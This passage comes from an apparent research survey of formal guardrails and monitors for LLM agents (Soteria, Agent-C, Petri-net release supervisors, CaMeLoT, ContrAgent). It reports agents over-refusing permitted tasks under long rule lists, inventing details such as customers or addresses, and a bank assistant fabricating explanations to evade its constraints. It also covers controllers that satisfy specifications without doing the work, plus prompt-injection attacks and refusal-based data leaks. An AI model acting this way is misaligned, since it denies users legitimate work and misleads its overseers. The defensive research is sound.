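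The ablation doesn't include the monitor without a plan, so it can't show how much the plan helps an agent recover from a block. The closest comparison is AgentSpec, which used a translation of the same rules and reached 50% with GPT-5.4-mini and 36% with Gemini. But AgentSpec missed some violations, so it isn't quite equivalent to the monitor.

### Do safety and usefulness have to compete?

He and colleagues conclude that agents don't have to choose between following the rules and finishing tasks. The perfect compliance score is weak evidence for this, because the monitor enforces the same formulas that the scoring uses. If it blocks every call that would break a formula, the scoring can't find any such violations. A few Toolathlon rules are different because they require an action, such as reading a file back after writing it. Blocking can't make an agent do that, so compliance there also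 depends on the plan and on the model following it. The researchers also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results, so they partly fitted the rules to the tasks they were scoring.

The formulas also don't capture the whole policy. Sah and colleagues counted it as a violation if an agent made an irreversible change without the customer's explicit confirmation, but none of Soteria's airline or retail formulas requires confirmation. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the printed formula accepts either amount in either case, so an agent could overpay for a delay and still score as fully compliant. Safe success rates from studies with different rule lists therefore aren't comparable.

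The success rates are better evidence. With Opus 4.6, the completion rate across all runs, safe or unsafe, rose from 64.0% without a guardrail to 88.0% with one on the airline tasks, and from 53.5% to 90.4% on the retail tasks. The improvement therefore isn't just an effect of counting only safe runs.

Much of the retail gain seems to come from getting Opus to act when it otherwise would have hesitated. Without a guardrail, Opus made the required kind of change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and it handed 23 tasks to a human. In one of those, it spent 11 calls identifying the customer, the order and the product for an exchange, then transferred the customer without making the exchange. With a plan that named the next step, it completed the exchange. None of the alternatives had such a plan, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of good instructions from the effect of enforcing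 rules.

On Toolathlon, Opus completed 13 tasks (30.2%) without a guardrail and 8 (18.6%) with Soteria. But 8 of the 13 unguarded completions broke a rule, so safe success rose from 5 tasks to 8 with Soteria. Whether this is an improvement depends on the rules. One rule requires an agent to list a directory's contents before writing a file there. A user who got a correct file from an agent that skipped this step might well prefer to have no guardrail.

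Soteria's advantage over simpler monitors is also uncertain for at least one model. In five repeated airline experiments with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria averaged 50.8% safe success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The researchers' budget limited Soteria to three planning retries in these experiments. Checking plans raised the cost of an airline task with Opus to about $0.80, from $0.32 without a guardrail, but Toolathlon tasks became cheaper, at $0.43 instead of $0.97.

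Each τ²-bench task has a correct final state, and Opus's scores show that agents can usually reach it within Soteria's formulas. The experiments are therefore good evidence that agents can find a permitted way to finish a task more often with help, but they provide no evidence about tasks where the rules allow no such way.

### Making the model write a different call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system developed at the University of Illinois that intervenes earlier than Soteria's monitor. Agent-C checks a tool call while the model is still generating it. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another, until one complies or the attempts run out.

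Suppose a customer asks about an order, and the agent starts to look it up without confirming who is asking. The rule requires a successful identity check first, and the order must belong to the person identified. Agent-C discards the lookup before it runs and steers the model towards a call that complies, such as the identity check.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C has access to the probabilities of possible next words, so it can go back to an earlier point in the call and try a likely alternative. Commercial providers don't reveal all these probabilities, so with their models Agent-C has to request the whole call again. If it runs out of attempts, it puts an error message in the conversation, and the agent continues much as it would after an ordinary rejection. Agent-C guarantees that any call that goes through complies, but not that the model will find a compliant call or that such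 a call will bring the task closer to completion.

On τ-bench, Agent-C raised the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed within the rules from 71.8% to 75.2%, and GPT-5's share from 66.1% to 70.6%. Compliance reached 100% for both, though here too Agent-C enforced the same rules it was scored on. On the retail tasks, the type of guardrail made a large difference for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. It completed 25.5% of tasks within the rules on its own, 53.3% with Agent-C, and 37.4% with AgentSpec, which rejected forbidden calls with an error message. With DynaGuard, in which another model judges each call, it completed 9.6%.

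Agent-C also looks ahead in a limited way. Before Agent-C accepts a call, its solver checks whether the calls so far could still lead to an ending that satisfies all the rules at once. If one rule required the agent to close every file it opened and another forbade closing files, Agent-C would block the agent from opening one, because no compliant ending would remain. Soteria's monitor would let the agent open the file, since it checks rules about later actions only when the task ends.

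But an agent can follow every rule without finishing its task, so if the rules only prohibit things, the solver would allow calls that leave the task impossible to complete. A developer could partly fix this by adding the goal as a rule, since Agent-C's language can require that a certain call happen at some point. The solver would then reject any call after which the rules made the goal impossible. It would still miss obstacles outside the rules because it has no model of how the tools behave. For example, if a manager had refused approval three times, the solver would still treat approval on the fourth request as possible.

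## A software release agent that could never release

In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu (2026) modelled the rules and tools of a software release agent and computed the least restrictive supervisor that keeps the agent safe and able to end its runs. For one version of the deployment system, they found that no safe supervisor could ever let the agent release anything, even though each rule was ordinary.

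The supervisor is part of a trusted program, the execution harness, that sits between the language model and its tools. When the model proposes a tool call, the harness carries it out only if the proposal corresponds to a known action, a validator accepts its arguments, the action is possible in the current state, and the supervisor permits it.

### Approvals that an action uses up

Gu and Zhu represent the current state with a Petri net, a type of diagram for processes that share resources. Carl Adam Petri established the theory of Petri nets in 1962, according to an award citation on the University of Hamburg's *Prof. Dr. Carl Adam Petri* page.

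A Petri net consists of places, which hold marks, and transitions, which represent actions and events. Arrows lead from places to transitions and from transitions to places. A transition can fire only if every place with an arrow to it holds a mark. When it fires, it takes one mark from each of those places and adds one to each place its own arrows lead to. The state of the system is the number of marks in each place. (Most of the literature calls the marks tokens, but language models also process text in units called tokens.)

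Suppose that a manager's approval puts a mark in a place called *approved*, and that each deployment takes one out. If the place starts empty, then

marks in *approved* = approvals − deployments ≥ 0,

so deployments can never outnumber approvals. When the place is empty, the agent can't deploy, however persuasively it words the request. The net enforces this for any number of approvals, whereas a finite automaton needs a fixed limit on how many unused approvals it can count.

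Gu and Zhu call an approval spent if the action uses it up, and tested if the action puts it back. If deployment only tests the approval, one approval allows any number of deployments. An approval can also carry a fingerprint of the file the reviewer approved, which stops the agent from using it for a different file.

Consuming each approval when it is used prevents reuse, but it can also leave the agent unable to continue, as it did in the earlier example with one approval per change window. A place that holds a budget enforces the budget but doesn't ensure that the agent finishes before the budget runs out.

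In a running system, an agent may also use up an approval without finding out whether the action took place. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 and never receives the acknowledgement. If it asks again and gets a new single-use token under the same approval, the money may go out twice. In 10,152 runs with uncertain outcomes of this kind, agents proposed an equivalent action again 39.8% of the time.

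Refusing every second attempt would prevent double payments, but it would also block an agent whose first transfer had failed. CapLease, Xu and colleagues' system, keeps a lasting record of the approval and lets the agent retry with the same identifying key. A payment service that recognises the key returns the earlier result instead of paying again. If the service ignores the key, a second payment is still possible.

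### From request to release

The release agent's net has 20 places and 18 transitions. The agent plans a patch, then runs the tests and a security scan in either order. If the results are acceptable, it requests a human review. Approval puts a mark in *approved*, and starting the rollout uses up both that mark and the only slot in the change window.

An incident can freeze releases at any time. The net represents this with one mark that moves between two places, *no freeze* and *frozen*. The agent can start a rollout only while the mark is in *no freeze*. The only forbidden outcome is a release going live during a freeze.

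A run can end in three ways, and all of them count as terminal states:

- The release goes live.
- A failed check or a rejected review stops the task.
- An abort step discards a rollout that a freeze has interrupted.

The supervisor can refuse the agent's own actions but can't prevent an incident or end a freeze. In their main comparison, Gu and Zhu also let it refuse check results and the reviewer's decision. This is unrealistic, and they separately consider a supervisor that can't refuse either.

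### Removing states until nothing changes

To find the supervisor, a program lists every state the net can reach and then removes states in two steps.

1. It removes the forbidden states. It then removes any state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state, and repeats this until no such state is left.
2. It removes any state from which the run can no longer reach a terminal state through the states that remain.

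Step 2 may remove a state that an uncontrollable event can still reach from a remaining state, so the program repeats steps 1 and 2 until neither removes anything.

The supervisor permits exactly those actions that lead to a remaining state. If the program has removed the starting state, no safe nonblocking supervisor exists. Otherwise, this supervisor is safe and nonblocking, and it permits every action that any other safe nonblocking supervisor permits. The program does this work before the agent runs, so at run time the harness only looks up the current state in a table.

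The simplest version of the release agent shows why the steps have to alternate. In this version, completing a rollout immediately puts the release live, a freeze never ends, and there is no abort step. The supervisor is allowed to stop a rollout from completing.

The net has 27 reachable states. Step 1 removes the one in which a release went live during a freeze. Step 2 removes two more frozen states, one in which the agent has an approval but can't start the rollout, and one in which a rollout is under way but can't safely complete. Each of these two has a counterpart without a freeze, which an incident would turn into the frozen state, so repeating step 1 removes both counterparts. To stay within the remaining 22 states, the supervisor must stop the reviewer from approving anything.

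### Five versions of the deployment system

Gu and Zhu ran this computation on five versions of the net.

| Version | Reachable states | Left after step 1 | Left at the end | States the agent can reach under the supervisor | Can it release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent freezes, no abort | 27 | 26 | 22 | 20 | No |
| Permanent freezes, with abort | 28 | 27 | 25 | 20 | No |
| Freezes can end, with abort | 30 | 28 | 28 | 28 | Yes |
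| The same, but rollouts complete by themselves | 30 | 26 | 24 | 20 | No |
| Rollouts complete by themselves, with a separate publish step | 32 | 30 | 30 | 30 | Yes |

Adding an abort step solves only part of the problem. If a freeze interrupts a rollout, the abort step can discard the rollout so that the run ends properly. But an agent that holds an approval when a permanent freeze begins has no rollout to abort and can't start one, so the supervisor still has to prevent approval.

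If freezes can end, that agent can wait and start the rollout later. The program then removes only the forbidden states, and the agent can release. But this result relies on the supervisor being able to stop a rollout from completing once it has started.

### When a rollout completes by itself

In practice, the deployment infrastructure completes a rollout without further action from the agent, so the harness has no action to block. Gu and Zhu therefore changed completion to an uncontrollable event and left everything else the same, which meant the agent could never release.

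The reason becomes clear by working backwards from the forbidden outcome:

- If a rollout is under way during a freeze, it may complete and go live, so the program removes this state.
- If a rollout is under way and there is no freeze, an incident may start one, so this state goes too.
- Starting a rollout always leads to a removed state, so the supervisor must refuse it even when every check has passed and no freeze is in force.
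- An agent with an approval can then neither start a rollout nor end its run, so the program removes the approved states, and the supervisor has to prevent approval.

The supervisor can permit the abort step but can't force it to happen before the rollout completes, so the step doesn't help. The freeze may also end too late. Step 1 alone forbids starting a rollout, even without the requirement to end runs properly. Gu and Zhu therefore conclude that no safe supervisor, nonblocking or not, allows a deployment.

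The agent can't start a rollout, however unlikely an incident is, because a release must never go live during a freeze. In a later calculation, Gu and Zhu assume that rollouts complete 50 times as fast as incidents arrive. An incident would then interrupt only about 2% of rollouts, but even that chance prevents the agent from starting one.

If the supervisor also can't block check results or the reviewer's decision, more states have to be removed. A reviewer might approve, so the supervisor has to stop the agent from requesting a review. A patch that has passed its checks then can't proceed, so the supervisor has to keep the agent from reaching that state too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, until only the six terminal states remain. The starting state isn't among them, so no safe nonblocking supervisor exists.

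This more realistic model is also more useful to an engineer because the program now reports that the problem has no solution. Before, it produced a supervisor that met the formal requirements by preventing every approval.

Splitting the rollout into two steps fixes this. The infrastructure still completes the first step by itself, but that step only stages the release. The second step publishes it, and the supervisor can refuse that step. If a freeze begins during the rollout, the release can wait in staging until the freeze ends. The program then removes only the two forbidden states, so the agent can release. This remains true even if the supervisor can't refuse check results or reviews.

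No rule became weaker, since publishing during a freeze is still forbidden and each approval still covers one rollout. The company could instead have let rollouts that began before a freeze go live during it, but that would have reduced the protection. The kind of coordinator described earlier couldn't have made this repair, because it can only remove actions.

The repair relies on freezes ending. The net has no step for aborting a staged release, so a release caught by a freeze can only wait. If freezes were permanent, that state would be removed, the removals would continue backward from it, and the supervisor would again have to prevent approval.

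### When stopping counts as finishing

In three of the five versions, the supervisor is nonblocking but the agent never releases anything. The agent can still plan a patch, run the checks and request a review, but the review can end only in rejection. Because rejection counts as a terminal state, every run can still end properly, which is all that nonblocking requires.

Nonblocking also sets no limit on how long a run may take. *Quantitatively Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a delivery vehicle that can always reach its customers but may drive back and forth between two storage zones indefinitely.

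They propose stricter conditions that limit the number of steps it takes to reach either any marked state or each one separately. They also cite earlier work that requires every task to be completable. Requiring every marked state to stay reachable wouldn't suit the release agent, though, because a run that has ended in rejection can't also end in a release.

Counting only a live release as finishing doesn't work here either, because a patch that fails its tests shouldn't be released. That definition suited the earlier examples, in which every run was supposed to succeed. Here it would make a failed test a dead end that the supervisor can't prevent, so even the version with a separate publish step would fail the check.

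A better check for this agent is whether a release is still possible from every state in which the run hasn't ended. The two versions that can release pass this check, and the other three fail it at the starting state. Gu and Zhu test only whether the agent can reach any state with a live release, which is a weaker check but enough to catch the three failures.

### Why refusing less can cause more refusals

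In traditional supervisory control, a disabled event doesn't happen. When a guardrail blocks an agent's action, however, the agent receives an error and may propose the same action again, and every proposal requires a call to the language model. Gu and Zhu studied this with a simplified agent that picks each proposal at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

In their first example, the agent can go straight to its goal or enter a room on the way. The room is safe, but once inside, the agent may propose a dangerous action, which the supervisor always refuses. Let a be the probability that the agent proposes entering the room, and b the probability that a proposal made inside is for the dangerous action.

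- If the supervisor permits entry, the task takes 1 + a/(1 − b) calls on average.
- If the supervisor refuses entry, it takes 1/(1 − a).

Suppose a is 0.5 and an injected instruction keeps telling the agent to take the dangerous action, so b is 0.99. The task then takes 51 calls on average if the supervisor permits entry and 2 if it doesn't. The ratio of the two averages grows without limit as b approaches 1.

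Both supervisors are nonblocking, but if the agent may make only 20 calls, it runs out in 41% of runs with the permissive supervisor and in about one in a million with the stricter one.

The same effect can determine which of its two checks the release agent runs first. Suppose that after the tests, but before the scan, the agent requests an immediate deployment with probability h and otherwise proposes the scan. The harness refuses the deployment because it hasn't been approved, and the agent tries again. At any other point where a check remains, 15% of the agent's proposals are invalid, and the rest are for a remaining check, split evenly if both remain.

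The supervisor can avoid these premature requests by making the agent run the scan first. It then has to refuse the tests until the scan is done, which adds 20/17, or about 1.2, refusals on average. If the order were free, the agent would run the tests first half the time. It would then cause h/(1 − h) refusals on average before the scan, compared with 3/17 between the checks if the scan came first. Fixing the order therefore saves

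½ × (h/(1 − h) − 3/17)

refusals. The saving equals the cost when h = 43/60, or about 72%. Above that, the supervisor that causes the fewest refusals makes the scan come first. It needs only one extra place in the net, which gains a mark when the scan runs and loses it when the tests run.

At h = 0.9, fixing the order avoids about 3 refusals per run overall, and at h = 0.98 it avoids about 23. If the agent makes premature requests equally often after either check, the order doesn't matter and the supervisor doesn't impose one.

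These calculations require an estimate of the agent's behaviour. A wrong estimate can lead to many extra calls, but it can't make the agent unsafe, because the refined supervisor only adds refusals to a supervisor that is already safe. In the room example, refusing entry looks better if a is estimated at 0.5 and b at 0.99. If the true values are 0.99 and 0.01, the agent almost always asks to enter and would almost always leave without trouble. Refusing entry then takes 100 calls on average, compared with 2 if entry were permitted.

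With the two checks, forcing the order unnecessarily is a much smaller mistake. If the agent never makes a premature request, the forced order adds only about 1.2 refusals per run.

### How agents respond to refusals

Gu and Zhu acknowledge that a real agent may change its behaviour after a refusal, repeat the same call or give up. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) examined what five Qwen models did after 1,613 policy refusals on τ²-bench. When the guardrail gave no reason, the models repeated the same call and were refused again after 30% of refusals. When it named the broken rule and added a hint, that share fell to 22%, and blocked calls fell from 983 to 719.

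Explanations also helped agents recover, though not often. Agents later met the missing requirement and carried out the action in 9.1% of cases with an explanation and 5.5% without one. Xu and colleagues found a larger effect on 100 tasks in which agents were under attack. Structured feedback raised the number of tasks completed safely from 9 to 37, and replanning based on the reason for the refusal raised it to 55.

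In Gu and Zhu's cost model, the harness doesn't reveal which actions it would permit, because that information would change what the agent proposes. Gu and Zhu also see a security benefit in withholding it. An injected instruction could make an agent try a protected action, infer something confidential from the refusal, and leak it through a later call that the harness permits. Explanations that help an uncompromised agent recover from a refusal may therefore also help an attacker.

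Developers can't estimate how much harm refusals do from recordings of an agent that ran without any. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves this with two systems that behave identically until a guardrail blocks an action. One then stops safely, while the other proposes a new violation. Ray also ran 389 tasks with and without a guardrail that blocked most tool calls. An attack succeeded only without the guardrail in 34 tasks, and only with it in 5. An estimate for Gu and Zhu's calculation should therefore come from runs in which the harness refuses actions.

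### From the net to a running system

Gu and Zhu prove that a supervisor that is safe on the net also keeps the running system safe, provided that four assumptions hold:

- The net starts in a state that matches reality. It must not, for example, contain an approval that nobody gave.
- The harness records each real step as the right transition. It must not mistake a call that deletes the production database for one that deletes a test copy.
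- The net treats every unsafe situation as forbidden.
- Nothing bypasses the harness. The agent can't reach the deployment service directly, and the harness learns of every incident before it permits another action.

They prove no such result for finishing a task. They assume that the net includes everything the real system does, but not that the real system can do everything in the net. Suppose the net allows a freeze to end, but the only person who could end it has left the company. The net then shows a route to release that doesn't exist. The harness can also block a task itself, since it stops permitting actions and calls a human if it observes an event the net doesn't allow for.

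The net and supervisor also don't check what a permitted call contains. If a reviewer approves a patch with a hidden backdoor, the agent can release it. Gu and Zhu don't analyse the validator, which is meant to check arguments.

The model is also small, with at most 32 reachable states. Gu and Zhu wrote it by hand for one request, one reviewer and one change window. The number of states can grow exponentially as marks carry more information, and the paper leaves methods for large nets to future work.

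The only test of the harness in operation used a script in place of a language model. The script sometimes proposed a step too early or followed an injected instruction to deploy at once. Even with no injected instructions, about 15% of runs without the harness ended in an unauthorised deployment, and a classifier that looked only for injections didn't help with those. The harness prevented every unauthorised deployment and let the script complete every task, though it also refused about 1.5 harmless proposals per run. But the script always carried on after a refusal, every check and review succeeded, and no incident occurred. The test therefore shows that the approval rule works, but not whether a language model would keep going after a refusal or how the harness handles a freeze.

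## Security-response plans checked before they run, and what a passed check can miss

The release agent's supervisor had to account for everything the agent might do, and people had to model all of it by hand. Checking only the plan an agent has written for its current task takes much less work. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model checker, a program that tests whether every possible run of a model satisfies a formula. Its main example is an agent that responds to security alerts.

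CaMeLoT extends CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that Google DeepMind presented in 2025. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email. CaMeL uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in restricted Python. The other extracts facts, such as an address, from untrusted text but has no access to tools. An injected instruction can therefore change a value the plan uses, but not the plan's steps. CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may read it, and applies rules to these records to allow or deny each tool call while the plan is running.

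These rules check one call at a time, so they can't easily express a requirement such as "close every ticket you open", which no single call breaks. And if a plan omits an approval that its last step needs, the agent may investigate for an hour before a rule stops it. CaMeLoT checks the plan before the agent calls any tool, and CaMeL's own rules still apply when the plan runs.

### One alert, eight tool calls

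Suppose an alert suggests that an attacker has taken over a computer called workstation-17. A good plan makes eight calls. It fetches the alert, checks the sender's reputation, scans the attachments, confirms which computer is affected, opens a ticket, requests approval from the incident response team, isolates the computer from the network and resolves the ticket.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for this job. The table shows simplified versions of four, written in the temporal notation introduced earlier, with AX meaning "at the next step on every run".

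| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Request approval before isolating a computer | AG(isolate → approval requested) |
| Resolve or escalate every ticket | AG(open ticket → AF(resolve or escalate)) |
| Isolate the computer | AF isolate |
| Don't isolate straight after scanning attachments | AG(scan → AX not isolate) |

CaMeLoT turns the plan into a finite-state model that has one state for each tool call, plus a start and an end state, and branches wherever the plan does. The model also tracks yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has requested approval and whether a value came from an untrusted source.

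If the planner leaves out the approval request, the model checker finds that the first formula is false and returns a path from the start to the isolation step, where "approval requested" is still false. CaMeLoT turns this path into a plain-English explanation and sends it to the planning model with the broken rule and general repair instructions. The planner adds the missing request, and CaMeLoT checks the new plan. This repeats until a plan passes or the planner runs out of attempts.

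### A request is not an approval

The good plan passes all seven rules, yet it isolates the computer no matter how the response team replies. The approval rule checks only that the agent requested approval. The model doesn't represent what a tool does or returns, so CaMeLoT can't distinguish approval from refusal.

A more careful plan would isolate the computer if the team agrees and escalate the ticket if it doesn't. But this plan breaks the third rule, because the computer stays connected when the team refuses. If isolation requires consent and the team can refuse, no plan can guarantee isolation on every path. This conflict is missing from the formulas only because they count a request for consent as consent.

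Replacing AF with EF in the third rule would resolve the conflict, because the plan would then need only at least one path that isolates the computer. Nikolaou and colleagues use a similarly weak formula in another example, where a user asks an agent to look through recent bank transactions and change a password if anything looks suspicious. The formula requires that a password change remain possible after the agent checks the transactions. AF would have required the agent to change the password every time.

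### What the tests found

The first experiment ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, with the two systems' rules matched as closely as possible. The runs included no attacks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans.

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both systems allowed the plan and it did the task | 42 |
| Both allowed the plan but it didn't do the task | 22 |
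| Both blocked the plan | 17 |
| Only CaMeL blocked the plan | 9 |
| Only CaMeLoT blocked the plan | 7 |

Nikolaou and colleagues emphasise that the two systems agreed in 59 of the 75 cases where the plan didn't simply fail. Comparing one check with two is more useful to someone who wants the tasks done. CaMeL alone let the agent complete 49 tasks. With CaMeLoT in front of it, a plan has to pass both checks, which leaves 42 tasks.

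Six of the seven tasks that only CaMeLoT blocked involved office work such as email and calendars. CaMeLoT probably blocked them because it has to approve or block a plan before the data is available. For example, a calendar entry is trustworthy if the user wrote it, but CaMeLoT can't determine who wrote it until the plan runs, so it treats the entry as untrusted, while CaMeL can check the actual entry.

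The researchers switched repair off in this experiment, except to replace code that CaMeLoT couldn't process. With repair fully on, the planner might have fixed some of the blocked plans. They don't report how many repairs succeeded or failed in the other experiments either, so it's unclear how well the repair loop works.

In the second experiment, the researchers made seven versions of the good plan, each altered to break a different security rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught only the one that used an untrusted value. CaMeLoT also caught all four bad plans that a model wrote, for instance after a user said there was no time for approval. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't express, so they expected it to do badly.

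### Safe plans that fail the check

CaMeLoT's model leaves out the conditions on branches and loops. Suppose a plan requests approval if a computer is important and, several steps later, isolates the computer under the same condition. When this plan runs, the request always comes before the isolation. But the model includes an impossible run that skips the request and still isolates the computer, so CaMeLoT rejects the plan. The planner could fix this by putting both steps in the same branch.

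Loops cause similar trouble because a loop in the model can run any number of times, including zero. If a plan confirms three named computers in a loop and then isolates them, the model includes a run that skips the confirmations. A loop in the model can also repeat forever. Unless loops are assumed to end, this violates any rule that something must eventually happen after the loop.

This approximation keeps the model finite and ensures it doesn't miss a forbidden order of steps inside a loop. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that it may block safe plans, and they expect that a false alarm will often require only one round of repair. They don't count how often false alarms happen.

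### Adding the user's goal to the rules

CaMeLoT can also derive requirements from the user's request, such as "the agent must send this message", and check them along with the security rules, since a plan that does nothing breaks no prohibition. A language model picks from a fixed list of requirement types, and ordinary code turns its choices into formulas.

The fixed list matters because models make mistakes when they write the formulas themselves. GPT-4.1 nano produced entirely valid formulas for only 12 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 96. With the list, every formula was valid. But a valid formula can state the wrong goal. The derived requirements named exactly the right actions for 85 of the 97 tasks, or 88 if conditional actions count as correct. An extra requirement could make CaMeLoT reject a plan that does exactly what the user asked.

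The researchers derived requirements for 20 further cases and tested each requirement on one correct plan and one that broke it. CaMeLoT accepted all the correct plans and rejected all the others. Because the researchers wrote these plans by hand, the result shows that the formulas work, but not that a planner can satisfy them.

### A failed search does not prove a task impossible

A pass shows that one plan obeys the rules and, if the formulas require it, that the plan ends and includes the required actions. This result applies only to a model of the plan that assumes every tool works. A failure is harder to interpret because, when the planner runs out of attempts, there may be no acceptable plan or the planner may not have found one.

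Another of the researchers' examples shows how this could happen. A user wants to message Bob, whose email address appears only in a chat channel. The plan is to read the channel, have the second model extract the address and send the message. CaMeLoT rejects the plan because one rule forbids messages to an address from an untrusted source. If the agent has no trusted directory, it can't get the address any other way, so the plan can't be repaired without evading the rule.

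A planner that invented an address for Bob would pass this rule, because CaMeLoT trusts any value the planner writes directly into the plan. Models do invent such details, as the customer service agents did when they searched for made-up customers.

CaMeLoT also doesn't compare the rules with each other. If the rules conflict, every plan that reaches the goal fails the check, but no failed check shows that the rules are the cause. The plan check that He and colleagues built into Soteria has the same limit.

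A model checker could determine whether any plan can obey the rules and reach the goal if it had a model in which the agent may call any available tool at any point. A run of that model that does both is a candidate plan, and if there is no such run, no plan can do both. But this model would be far larger than a model of eight calls in a row, and even checking single plans is unproven for long tasks. Dantas and colleagues found no study that had model-checked plans at the scale of realistic software work, which may involve hundreds of actions.

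### A robot controller that meets its specification by giving up

A program can also satisfy a formula in a way the formula's author never intended. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, found this in robot controllers that involve no language model. An algorithm called a synthesiser builds a controller that provably meets a formal specification, if one exists. The controller decides which action the robot tries next, and each action returns success or failure.

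A simulated robot must fetch butter and bread from a kitchen and put them on the dining table. No controller can guarantee delivery if every attempt to move might fail, so the specification has the form "if the assumptions about the world hold, the robot delivers the food". An if-then statement is also true when its first part is false, so a controller that can make an assumption false can meet the specification without delivering anything.

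Conner and colleagues compared three ways of dealing with failed attempts. In the table, "again and again" means infinitely often.

| What the specification says | How a run can avoid delivery | Result for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that, again and again, either the robot isn't attempting a move or the move succeeds | Every move fails, but the assumption holds whenever the robot pauses to log a failure | No controller exists |
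| Assume that, again and again, either no move is outstanding or a move succeeds | The controller stops attempting moves, so the outstanding one never succeeds | A controller exists, but it can get trapped |
| Guarantee that, again and again, either the food is delivered or an attempt fails | Attempts keep failing forever | A controller exists and has no traps |

To fix the first version, the second adds a memory that switches on when the robot attempts a move and stays on until a move succeeds. Pausing to write a log entry then no longer excuses the controller from delivering the food. But only the controller can start a move. If it stops trying after a failure, no move can succeed, so the memory stays on, the assumption is permanently false, and the controller no longer has to deliver the food.

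In one controller the researchers examined, the robot could enter a cycle of three states in which it repeatedly tried to put an item down and never moved again. Every step in this livelock obeyed the safety rules.

The same thing could happen with the security agent. Suppose its specification requires it to close the ticket if every isolation awaiting approval is eventually approved. If the agent marks an isolation as awaiting approval but never sends the request, the condition fails, and the agent can leave the ticket open without violating the specification.

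The researchers tried adding a guarantee that the robot must keep retrying, but this didn't change the controller, because the new guarantee also lapses once the assumption is false.

### Auditing the finished controller

Conner and colleagues therefore check the controller itself after synthesis. Their audit first checks for states with no next step and actions without a proper outcome. It then finds every cycle the controller can enter and flags any from which the controller can no longer reach the goal. For a goal that stays achieved once the robot reaches it, this amounts to checking AG EF goal on the controller's states.

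They synthesised the delivery controller 44 times with the second version of the specification, varying the encoding of the robot's actions and the order of the variables. All 44 controllers had a trap. The controllers they built with this version for a robot that must also open the fridge and pantry, and for a quadcopter that flies through gates, also had traps. Controllers for a coffee machine and a river-crossing puzzle had none, although their specifications contained the same flaw. The software does not turn a controller with a trap into a runnable program, so none of these robots ran one.

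With the third version, every controller that the researchers turned into a program passed the audit, and they recommend this version as the default. The longest audit took 75 milliseconds, while synthesising some of the controllers took hours.

An earlier test, applied to the specification before synthesis, checks whether a controller could make the assumptions false. It flagged every specification that led to a trap, but also several that led to sound controllers, so used alone it would have rejected some designs that work.

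A controller can pass the check and still never complete its task. If a move keeps failing and the robot retries forever, the controller passes because a successful move would lead out of the cycle. The result also depends on what counts as the goal. For the quadcopter, the researchers counted both "finished" and "failed" as ends, so a pass shows that the controller can always end the flight, but not that it can always complete the mission. This definition suits a drone. When position tracking dropped out during real flights, the controller logged the failure and landed.

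### Obligations that are still open when a session ends

CaMeLoT needs a complete plan in advance, but many agents decide each step as they go. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which tracks obligations while the agent runs. Its rules are contracts that each pair an assumption about the agent's surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour.

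If a contract requires a confirmation after every refund, each refund opens an obligation. ContrAgent doesn't block anything at that point, because the agent may still send the confirmation later. When the session is about to end, ContrAgent lists the open obligations and prompts the agent to meet them. Like other monitors, it can't make the agent act, and it counts any obligations that remain open as failures.

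A stricter kind of contract specifies the agent's next action, and ContrAgent rejects any other. If another rule blocks that action, the agent is deadlocked.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer service tasks in seven fields, such as banking and healthcare. Some tasks are permitted and others forbidden, and the number of rules that apply ranges from 1 to 17. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

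| Guardrail | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Permitted tasks completed, 1–2 rules | Permitted tasks completed, 10 or more rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | 93% | 100% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 87% | 18% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 68% | 6% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 78% | 100% |

The last two columns show the effect of adding rules. With ten or more, an agent that had the rules in its prompt completed fewer than a fifth of the permitted tasks. ContrAgent let the agent complete all of these tasks and blocked every forbidden one in the same group, so the rules didn't conflict. The failures were over-refusals, which became more common as the policy got longer. ContrAgent avoided them because ordinary code evaluates its contracts.

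Unlike CaMeLoT, ContrAgent tests whether all the contracts can hold at once before any agent runs, and if they can't, it lists the smallest groups that conflict. But the test passes if any possible session satisfies every contract, and that may be a session in which the agent never attempts the task. The earlier pair of rules, under which an agent must close every file it opens but may not close files, would pass because an agent that never opens a file satisfies both. During the session, ContrAgent checks each contract separately, so unlike Agent-C, it would let the agent open a file that it could never close.

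## A bank assistant with no honest answer left

An agent that can't finish a task still has to tell the user something. If its rules also forbid it to say what is stopping it, it may make up an explanation. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, J.P. Morgan AI Research, June 2026) describes a bank assistant that did this and calls the behaviour constraint-evasive fabrication. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

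### Three error messages

The study grew out of an incident in an early test. The assistant had instructions to give out billing data only after the customer entered a one-time password, stay in character, never reveal its rules, and always try to help.

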